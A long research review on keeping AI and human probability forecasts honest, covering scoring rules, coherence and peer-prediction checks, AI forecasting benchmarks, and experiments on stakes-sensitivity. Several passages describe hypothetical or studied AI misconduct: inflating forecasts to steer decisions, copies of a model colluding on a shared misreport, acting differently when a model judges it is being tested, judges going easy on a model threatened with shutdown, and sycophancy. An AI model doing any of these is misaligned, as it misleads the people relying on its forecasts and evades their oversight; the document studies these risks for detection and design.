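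The forecasts were scored, but apparently nobody acted on them. Han and colleagues describe no step that publishes them or gives them to anyone who could act on them before the outcome. The models sent their search queries, but not the stored probabilities, to an outside search service. The method doesn't require this secrecy, since a company could run the same system on forecasts that its customers read.

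The group comparison would still offer some protection. For the project with a fixed point of 70% and an influence slope of 0.3, the best-scoring report is 85%. If the company publishes an attempt with that forecast, the chance of success is 74.5% and the attempt's expected penalty is 0.2010. An unpublished attempt that forecasts 70% for the same project has an expected penalty of 0.1920. The training program compares the published attempt with the unpublished ones, so it pushes the model back towards 70%. Subtracting the group average works like Hudson's zero-sum score, with the model's own attempts as the competing forecasts.

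This protection depends on all the attempts sharing one outcome. It disappears if the company compares scores across projects that received different forecasts or selects models by their record on published forecasts, which consequence-invariant training forbids.

Live outcomes can also go missing. Over five days, FutureWorld dropped about 36% of its questions because it couldn't find an answer in time. This biases the best-scoring report unless the missing outcomes resemble the rest. For example, if the system always finds out when an announcement happens but only half the time when it doesn't, the best-scoring report for a 30% chance is about 46%. The same bias affects an oracle whose grader might not survive a disaster.

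### Checking forecasts against one another

The outcome of a forecast about the next decade may not be known for years, but developers can already check whether the forecast is consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models how likely a stock's return on the next trading day was to fall within various ranges, using a separate conversation for each range. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations.

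- Between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- Between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- Between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two ranges together make up the third, so the last figure should have been 78.33%. Suppose a trader could buy and sell tickets priced at the forecast probabilities, with each ticket paying $1 if the return fell in its range. The trader could buy the first two tickets for a total of 78.33 cents, sell the third for 81.67 cents and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened to the stock. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning they fit some probability distribution.

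That distribution doesn't have to be the one the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster believes a project has a 70% chance of success but reports a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. This dishonest forecast passes the test because the two numbers add up to 100%, while an honest but careless forecaster who reports 70% and 32% fails. If developers scored the forecasts against outcomes, the lie about success would add 0.04 to the expected squared penalty, and the careless figure for failure would add only 0.0004. In an extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

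Coherence tests make selective lying harder. Suppose the forecaster inflates only the figure that the sponsor will read, giving a project a 90% chance of success. Asked separately, it honestly gives a 45% chance of succeeding on time and a 25% chance of succeeding late. These add up to 70%, not 90%, so the test detects the inconsistency. To avoid detection, the forecaster would have to anticipate every related question and adjust all its answers to match, even in conversations that share no memory.

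*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also measures incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee, but in a simulated market whose prices move as the trader buys. A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. Reporting a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure gives a profit of 0.011, so the forecaster narrowly fails. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so reporting 99% and 4% also fails, even though they total only 103%.

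Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked, while the models' squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some incoherence came from irrelevant details. For example, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Its incoherence almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions about a stock at once.

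They suggest using coherence as a training reward, which could work even for questions that won't resolve for ten years. But such training might break the link between coherence and accuracy, since a model can become coherent without learning anything about the world. Chandak and colleagues had some success with the reverse approach. They trained their model on outcomes, and its incoherence on long-range questions, measured by guaranteed profit, fell by 44%.

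### Market prices as targets

Developers can also train a forecaster to match prices in a prediction market, where the price of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens estimates the event's probability. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, did this because single outcomes are a noisy training signal. To measure the effect of such noise, Levy trained a small model on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 0 or 100, so an answer of 40 became 100 40% of the time. A model trained on the true answers got about 75% of the problems right, while one trained on the random replacements got about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for writing its answers in the correct format.

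Levy then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest questions. Each model read a short news summary and earned a higher reward the closer its forecast was to the current price. On the last 128 questions, which were new to the models, they matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024.

This comparison makes training on outcomes look worse than it is. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted dividing rewards by their spread, which moves the training target, and said that this weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. Turtel et al. and Chandak et al. did not divide by the spread, used many more questions and trained successfully on outcomes alone.

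Price targets also reward a forecaster for predicting the market price rather than the event. If it believes an event has a 70% chance but expects a market price of 60%, it does best by reporting 60%. It learns to imitate traders and is penalized for using knowledge they lack. A forecaster scored on outcomes might also copy the market because the price is good evidence, but it would gain by departing from the price whenever it knew better. FutureWorld's models could have copied the market in this way, since they were free to look up betting odds.

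### Agreement with other forecasters

Without an outcome or a market, developers can score forecasters against one another. The simplest method, reciprocal scoring, rewards each forecaster for predicting what a separate group will say. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a more elaborate version in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, where forecasters report one after another and the market has some chance of closing after each report. When it closes, it pays all but a few of them according to how close they came to the final forecast.

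The design relies on the final forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones. Suppose you believe a project has a 70% chance of success, and a later forecaster will learn something that moves the estimate to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. You expect that forecaster's report to average 70%, so under the logarithmic penalty that Srinivasan and colleagues use, your best report is 70%, the same as if the market had scored you on the outcome.

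The argument fails if the later forecaster doesn't know what you know. If private bad news has lowered your estimate to 40%, but you expect the final report to stay at 70%, you do best by reporting 70% and keeping the news to yourself. Sequential reporting can help because later forecasters can learn from earlier reports, but your report may then change the number used to score you. Even if everyone outside the market ignores a forecast, it can still influence reports inside the market, so the market's rules have to prevent forecasters from gaining by that influence.

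Forecasters could also agree to lie, and no outcome would expose them. If everyone honestly reports 70%, each has a penalty of 0.61. One who reports 90% while the others stay honest has an expected penalty of 0.76, so a forecaster does worse by lying alone. But if all report 90%, the penalty falls to 0.33, and if all report 100%, it falls to zero.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses such methods, known generally as peer prediction, to evaluate and train language models. It proves that a model loses if it alone deceives, and reports that the method resists deception without needing a stronger model as judge. Its theorems don't cover collusion, which the paper calls a challenging problem. Collusion seems a particular risk for AI systems, since copies of one model could all give the same misreport without communicating.

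*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, also questions ordinary self-resolving markets, which pay out according to their own final price, because nothing outside the market anchors that price. The survey describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which later proved right for 75% of the studies. The survey doesn't count this as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their pay.

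The table compares these signals for a forecaster that believes an event has a 70% chance but expects both the market estimate and its peers' forecasts to be 60%.

| Signal | Best report | What the signal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper score on a past or live outcome | 70% | Honesty and accuracy |
| Points for correct answers only | Any probability | Accurate answers, but not honest confidence |
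| Coherence | Any probability that fits its other reports | Consistency |
| Market price | 60% | Imitation |
| Agreement with peers | 60%, unless the peers will learn what it knows | Honesty if they will, imitation if they won't |

### How good AI forecasters are now

AI forecasters now roughly match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this result for its own benchmark, which uses questions that nobody can yet answer, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to measuring improving systems against this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters'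 predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Head-to-head contests avoid this problem. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking of individuals. In a separate Metaculus contest open to the public, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company,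 had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

Market prices are harder to beat. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the 230 Polymarket events that AlphaBet's developers also used. All 12 did worse than the market prices from the same dates. The best model had a squared error of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. The models could search only an archive of news articles, while traders could use anything they knew. Some ForecastBench questions give forecasters the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and that none had clearly beaten it.

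These results mostly concern ordinary forecasts, not conditional ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. Past records and live questions also provide less training for them, because forecasts about actions that nobody took are never scored.

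## Experiments on whether language models answer differently when the answer matters

The most direct experiment would be to ask a language model the same forecasting question in three separate conversations, changing only what the prompt says will happen to the answer. A script will file it unread, a manager will read it as advice, or the company will develop a product if it is 60% or more. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published as of December 2026. Researchers have instead varied the type of answer they ask for, how serious a mistake would be, or what a good answer would lead to, mostly on tasks other than forecasting.

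The experiment would need an outcome that the decision can't affect, such as demand for the product. If the forecast could affect the outcome, even an honest forecaster would answer the three prompts differently, because its belief would differ.

### Asking for a probability, a decision or a bet

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, came closest to testing whether models answer differently when the answer matters. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked how likely the event was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as which version of an experiment to follow up. Others offered a bet or stated how serious each kind of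 mistake would be.

If a model relies on one belief about a case throughout, its answers to some prompts should predict its answers to the rest. This held for the most capable models. A single number inferred from one group of answers put the other answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of that predictive power. This counts against the idea that capable models report one probability and act on another. But no prompt told the model what anyone would do with its probability, so the study can't show whether the probability would change if someone used it.

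*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* should therefore answer only if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. An honest model's confidence should stay the same, since the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and it made the choice implied by its own confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer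 made almost no difference. All ten models would have scored better if a simple program had applied the formula to their stated confidence.

So the steady confidence may reflect insensitivity to stakes more than honesty when stakes are high. A model that ignores a penalty on its own answers might also ignore a statement that a board will act on its forecast. That would keep its forecasts honest, but only as long as it ignored the stakes. Other studies have found models more responsive. In Smolin and Wilder's study, GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the decision thresholds in its prompts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models decided roughly rationally whether to take on paid contracts, given the chances of success they reported.

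*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' decisions in medical cases revealed information about the diagnosis that was missing from their stated probabilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues worked out how heavily models weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms. All the models they tested had difficulty describing their own trade-off or adopting one that the prompt specified.

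### Attaching a consequence to good work

A forecaster has a reason to skew its predictions only if it cares about their consequences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences that models express act as incentives.

The researchers first asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices that hadn't been used to fit them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome near the top of its ranking and another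 for an outcome near the bottom. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman ran further comparisons to check that the prompts could affect quality at all. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition.

| Comparison | Wins for the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
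| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could clearly do better, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't improve it. The models did worse when the outcome was harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Mentioning a sponsor probably doesn't explain the drop, because the models did no better with a preferred outcome than with no outcome at all. But the harmful causes were the same for every model, and Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained models to reject them. The drop could therefore be a learned reaction to harmful requests, unrelated to a model's own ranking of outcomes.

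These results may not carry over to forecasting, because writing a better essay takes work and changing a forecast from 70% to 75% takes none. A preference too weak to improve an essay might still change a forecast. The models may also not have believed that the sponsor was real. In *Do LLMs have desires*, an online discussion of the study, one commenter said it is hard to tell a model realistically that lives depend on an essay. Someone replied that stronger hints would create another problem, because models pick up on what researchers want from them.

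Models' preferences seem to affect their advice more than their accuracy in answering questions. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ranked five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. When users asked where to donate, the models' advice closely followed those rankings (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), even though the prompt described the choice as subjective. The models also answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern.

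A forecast can be checked against an outcome, much as an answer to a reading question can be checked. But a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 75% should have been 70%, so a model's preferences could still affect the number, as they could affect donation advice.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues asked three models to judge whether 1,520 AI-written responses were safe. They changed only a short statement about the consequences of the scores. Depending on the version, they told the judges that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

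The judges tended to become more lenient. In the most extreme case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of a set of borderline responses unsafe when it had no information about consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. On average, the share of responses judged unsafe fell by only about 2.7 percentage points on one safety benchmark and 0.5 on another.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. They suggest that any mention of high stakes prompts leniency. But a judge that wanted to help the other model would also be lenient in all three cases, to spare it from retraining or shutdown and to get it released. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test an added sentence irrelevant to the verdict, so the judges may have reacted to the extra text alone.

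### Do models favour good news?

A forecaster might lean towards pleasant outcomes whether or not anyone uses its forecasts. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models for this bias in *OptimismBench*. For each of 60 invented situations, they asked how likely it was to turn out well and, separately, how likely it was to turn out badly. The two answers should add up to 100%, so Cho and Koshiyama scored an excess as optimism (positive) and a shortfall as pessimism (negative). Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

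They also compared eleven models before and after alignment training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models by 5.6 to 16.2 points and raised those of all four Llama models by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Alignment training can therefore change a model's probabilities a great deal, and the direction depends on the developer's methods.

But a positive score means that, on average, a model overstates the chance of whichever outcome the question names. The score doesn't measure optimism, because it stays the same if the answers for success and failure are swapped. A model that gives every even gamble a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is very optimistic, yet scores zero. One that answers 60% to both questions scores +20 without favouring either outcome, and a company that asked it about only one of them would get an inflated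 figure.

In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) varied how desirable an outcome was. For example, they told four models that simulations gave a team a 50% chance of winning, then asked for the team's chances. The models answered 50% when they weren't given a role. Clear wishful thinking appeared only when they played a character with a stake in a sports match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the chance of a football result at 66.5% when its character badly wanted it and 40% when its character dreaded it. For draws from an urn, only some models showed this bias, and only when the prompt also told them to feel hopeful. The models were from early 2025, and the prompt had already given them the right answer, which left little room for wishful thinking.

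### Motive, flattery or wording

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment, and a model forecast a 70% chance of high demand when nobody would read its answer but 78% when the answer would decide whether to develop the product. The model might have given the higher forecast to make development more likely, or to tell the user what the user hopes to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It might also have been reacting only to the different wording. Further prompts could distinguish between these explanations.

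| Explanation | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to influence | Reverse the rule, so that a high forecast cancels the product | The forecast moves below 70% |
| Sycophancy | Say that the user hopes for low demand | The forecast falls, even if nobody will act on it |
| Sensitivity to wording | Add a sentence of similar length that has no bearing on the decision | The forecast moves about as much as before |

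Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, used a similar method to separate the influence of a model's own opinion from that of the user's. They made six models take sides on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake. In new conversations, a user leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. AI judges scored each reply from −4 to 4 by how strongly it backed the model's own side. If the model's replies score 3 when the user agrees with it and −1 when the user disagrees, their average, 1, measures the influence of the model's opinion, and half their difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's.

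The user's opinion influenced the models' answers by about half a point less when the decision was the user's own rather than hypothetical, while the influence of the models' own opinions stayed about the same. A real decision seems to have made these models less sycophantic without making them push their own views harder. But Pradhan and colleagues used only one wording for each type of request, so the wording could account for the change. The models also seldom revealed their own opinions. When they argued against the user's position on a hypothetical question, 85% of their replies didn't mention that they held a view.

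Sycophancy can come from training on users' approval. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a model on its conversations with simulated users and found that it became less honest under pressure when only 10% of the users were biased. Motives are harder to study because researchers don't know what motives a model has, if any. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) avoids this by assigning the model a payoff that conflicts with the user's, as in Crawford and Sobel's theory. Such a test can show whether a model acts on a motive given in its instructions, but not whether it has one of its own.

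Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's answers. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents identical market data and changed one sentence about earlier research. Claude Opus concluded that returns were predictable in 32% of cases when the sentence was sceptical, 46% when it was left out and 61% when it was encouraging. Part of this shift may be reasonable, since earlier research is evidence. A sentence about how a forecast will be used can be evidence too. If a board is about to vote on a product, the product has probably survived earlier reviews, so an honest forecaster might raise its estimate.

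A model's answers also vary when its instructions stay the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the test with identical instructions. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. Researchers testing forecasts would therefore need to repeat each version of their experiment many times before attributing a small difference to how people would use the answer.

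### Why honesty in tests may not carry over to use

Researchers may falsely tell a model that a board will act on its forecast, and the model may not believe them. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. If a model took all three prompts in the missing experiment for tests, it could give the same answer to each, and researchers still wouldn't know how it would answer if a board were going to act on its forecast.

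Ordinary forecasting benchmarks have a similar weakness. Because nobody acts on the answers, the benchmarks would not expose a forecaster with a stake in real decisions, or one that steers outcomes only once it has influence, as Hudson warned. A good benchmark record is reassuring only to the extent that the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

Tests could miss a large bias even if a model can only imperfectly tell them from real use. Suppose a model adds 15 percentage points to any forecast it thinks someone will act on, and none to a forecast it thinks is a test. If it guesses correctly nine times in ten, its forecasts will be 1.5 points too high on average in tests and 13.5 points too high in real use. If its beliefs are well calibrated, the added points will raise its average squared error in tests by only about 0.002, which would be easy to miss.

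Asking the model how it would behave is unlikely to help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine kinds of test, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's judgments for references to the stated consequences and found none, even where its verdicts had shifted. Measurements of a model's internal activity may be more informative. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet Pradhan and colleagues could use such measurements to identify which side it had chosen for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A similar method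 might detect a forecast that differs from the model's own estimate, but it requires access to the model's internals and may pick up something other than belief.

A company could also remove the cues that distinguish tests from use. As with the counterfactual oracle, it would collect forecasts for real decisions and only then choose at random which ones to read. Any shading would also affect the unread forecasts, and a large enough sample of those would reveal a consistent bias. The bias might be an honest mistake, so the company would need to compare it with the model's errors on similar questions when the model was sure nobody would use its answers.

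## Experiments with human forecasters

Experiments with people can test parts of the theory that are hard to test on language models. Researchers can pay one group for accuracy and not another, and participants have little reason to doubt that the money is real. Researchers also often know what the honest answer is, because they tell participants the probability of an event and then ask them to report it. Economists call this an induced belief. With a language model, researchers usually have to infer the belief from the model's other answers.

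### Paid and unpaid forecasts

People mostly give sensible forecasts even when nobody scores them, although in theory an unscored forecaster is indifferent between reports and could say anything. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, asked people for their beliefs in a simple two-player game. Some stated their beliefs without being paid for them, while others faced one of five payment schemes meant to make honest reporting the best strategy. The unpaid beliefs were as accurate as the paid ones, and the probabilities added up equally well, but the paid beliefs better predicted people's own choices in the game.

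People's moves are a clue to what they believe, so payment may have made their reports more honest without making them more accurate. Payment may also have made people think harder and then base their moves on the numbers they had just reported.

Payment made a large difference in a survey about inflation. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 US residents to forecast inflation over the next year. Half were offered no bonus for this forecast. The other half could earn $10 for a perfect forecast, and each percentage point of error halved the bonus. The researchers set the bonuses to keep average pay about the same in every group.

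| | No bonus on this forecast | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Average forecast | 6.13% | 2.73% |
| Standard deviation | 23.78 points | 16.98 points |

Professional forecasters expected 2.11% at the time. The people without a bonus probably weren't hiding a better forecast. Those on a flat fee relied on what they thought inflation already was, while people who were certain that a bonus depended on this forecast hardly used that shortcut. Drobot and colleagues attribute the improvement to effort and attention. In a second survey, people's forecasts also matched their spending plans more closely when they were paid for accuracy, much as people's beliefs in the game had matched their moves more closely when accuracy was paid.

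One paid group is relevant to designs that score only some forecasts. These 250 people knew that their bonus was equally likely to depend on this forecast or a later one. Compared with the forecasts of people paid a flat fee, theirs were about a third smaller in absolute value, while forecasts that were certain to count were about half as large. As with the counterfactual oracle, a smaller chance of being scored shouldn't change the best report. But here it also halved the expected reward for thinking carefully, and people seem to have responded to that.

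Payment doesn't always improve accuracy. According to Drobot and colleagues, earlier surveys found that it made no apparent difference to forecasts of recessions and unemployment. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) found that people reported induced beliefs equally accurately on average under a flat fee and two kinds of accuracy payment, although the flat fee drew more answers of exactly 50%. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), both payment schemes took people more time and effort than simply stating a belief and led to larger errors.

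The difference between the tasks may explain this. Forecasting inflation takes some thought, so a reward for thinking can improve the answer. Someone who has just been told a probability has much less to work out, and a complicated payment scheme gives them something else to think about. Drobot and colleagues chose their halving rule because it is easy to understand, even though it isn't strictly proper.

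### When explaining the score makes people less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested how people forecast when they know exactly how a scoring rule will reward them. They used the binarized scoring rule, which turns the squared penalty into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the forecaster can only win or lose, honest reporting should be best for anyone who wants the highest chance of winning, however much they dislike risk.

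In each of ten rounds, students learned the chance that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, then reported a probability *q* for red. They won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. When the true chance of red was 80%, their options included the following:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
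|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Every group heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

| What participants learned about the payment | People | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
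|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 60 | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 59 | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 60 | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 60 | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The full explanation nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The average false report in the fully informed group was off by about 17 percentage points. Only 15% of that group reported the stated chance in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who heard only that accuracy was best.

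A fifth group of 60 started with the minimal instructions but saw, after each round, the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

False reports in the fully informed group tended to move towards 50%. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red but raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. This can seem a good trade to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely, or who wants a decent chance either way. The mistake also costs only 8 cents on average, because it lowers the overall chance of winning the $8 prize by one point. Several students said afterwards that they stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

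Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between groups that about 38% of the false reports on uneven chances came from problems with the task itself, such as confusion about the question. They attribute about 25% to difficulty combining the two chances of winning, and the other 37% to some other feature of the incentives. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

The bias also affected beliefs that the researchers hadn't supplied. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition and analysed the answers of 142 students, who estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four at adding numbers. When students weren't told the details of the payment, men put their chance about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When students were told, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher who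 used only the version with the details would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

These results show that people may not report their true beliefs even when a strictly proper rule makes that their best strategy. They don't show that people are honest when nobody scores them, because everyone in the urn experiment knew they could win the prize, and only their knowledge of the formula varied.

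Evidence from outside the original team is still limited. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards 50%, but by reanalysing the same data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to repeat the experiment with 140 people at a conference but ended up with eight. Banko-Ferran and colleagues' online study is more useful, since the binarized rule again did worse than no payment. Danz and colleagues also found the problem with the ordinary squared penalty. Explaining the details of the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%, with 60 people in each group. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

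An AI forecaster may not share this weakness. Training doesn't require the model to understand the scoring rule, and it can detect a one-point difference in reward by averaging over thousands of forecasts. But if a developer describes the rule in a prompt, the model has to reason about it, as the students did, and could make the same mistake.

### When people want a particular answer to be true

The students had no reason to care which urn the computer picked, but people who care about the answer tend to distort their reports. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue, in *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, ran an experiment on giving and asked participants how common giving was among the others. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those who hadn't given anything reported that giving was rare, which made their own choice look normal. A simple payment for accuracy didn't reduce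 this bias.

A payment scheme can even create a reason to misreport. Some schemes pay people based on either their own performance on a test or a random draw, and the higher they report their chance of success, the more likely it is that their performance will determine whether they win. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people liked having control over the outcome and overstated their confidence in themselves by about 18% to get it. Like Boutilier's division head, they cared about something the score didn't include.

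People lie less than their financial interests would suggest. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for some numbers than for others. Nobody can catch an individual liar, so someone who cared only about money would always report the highest-paying number. *Preferences for Truth-telling* combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The pattern held even when the stakes were 500 times higher. Further experiments in the paper suggest that people hold back mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

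This is reassuring about people who give unscored forecasts, but it is easier to be honest about a die roll. Someone who rolls a two and reports a five knows they are lying, while someone who thinks a project has a 70% chance of success and reports 75% can easily believe that 75% was their estimate all along.

### When the answer may decide something

In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each possible action, and the organiser uses the prices to choose one. Choosing this way can reward traders for misreporting. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) report that there are many experiments and field studies on prediction markets but far fewer on decision markets. For prediction markets, a laboratory comparison found little difference between trading and reporting forecasts to a scoring rule. No similar comparison existed for decision markets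 at the time.

Even a well-run laboratory market would be a weak test of what a capable AI system might do. To manipulate the decision, a trader has to work out how a false price would change the organiser's choice, and how that choice would change the trader's own payoff. Many of Danz and colleagues' students couldn't find their best report even when nobody else was involved and the screen showed their chances of winning. If such students didn't manipulate a decision market, they might have missed an opportunity that a model able to plan several steps ahead might notice.

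The closest human test of the three uses of a forecast involved votes. In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) varied the chance that a yes-or-no vote would be binding, from zero to 100%. People voted much the same way whenever there was any chance that the vote would be binding, but differently when there was none.

Theory predicts this for a vote on what people want for themselves. If the vote counts, a false answer can only give the voter a worse result. A smaller chance of counting reduces the expected loss from answering falsely but doesn't remove it. If the vote has no chance of counting, there is no loss, and the voter has no more reason to be truthful than an unscored forecaster has.

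The experiment measured preferences, though, and forecasts could follow the opposite pattern. A voter who wants the product should vote for it, so any chance that the vote will count should encourage honesty. But a division head who wants the product has a reason to overstate demand as soon as somebody might act on an unscored forecast, which should make the forecast less honest.

The test also had no version in which the vote was advisory. A vote with a 50% chance of being binding is decisive half the time and ignored the other half, whereas a manager who takes advice may give it some weight every time.

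### Which human motives a trained model might lack

People may answer honestly without pay because they care about their reputation. Drobot and colleagues cite evidence that professional economic forecasters do well without being paid for accuracy, and note that professionals have a reputation to protect, unlike members of the public who answer a survey. We have no reason to assume that a model with no career and no memory between conversations has this motive. Developers could create a similar motive by rewarding a model for its record over many forecasts, but that would also bring back the incentive to make later questions easier.

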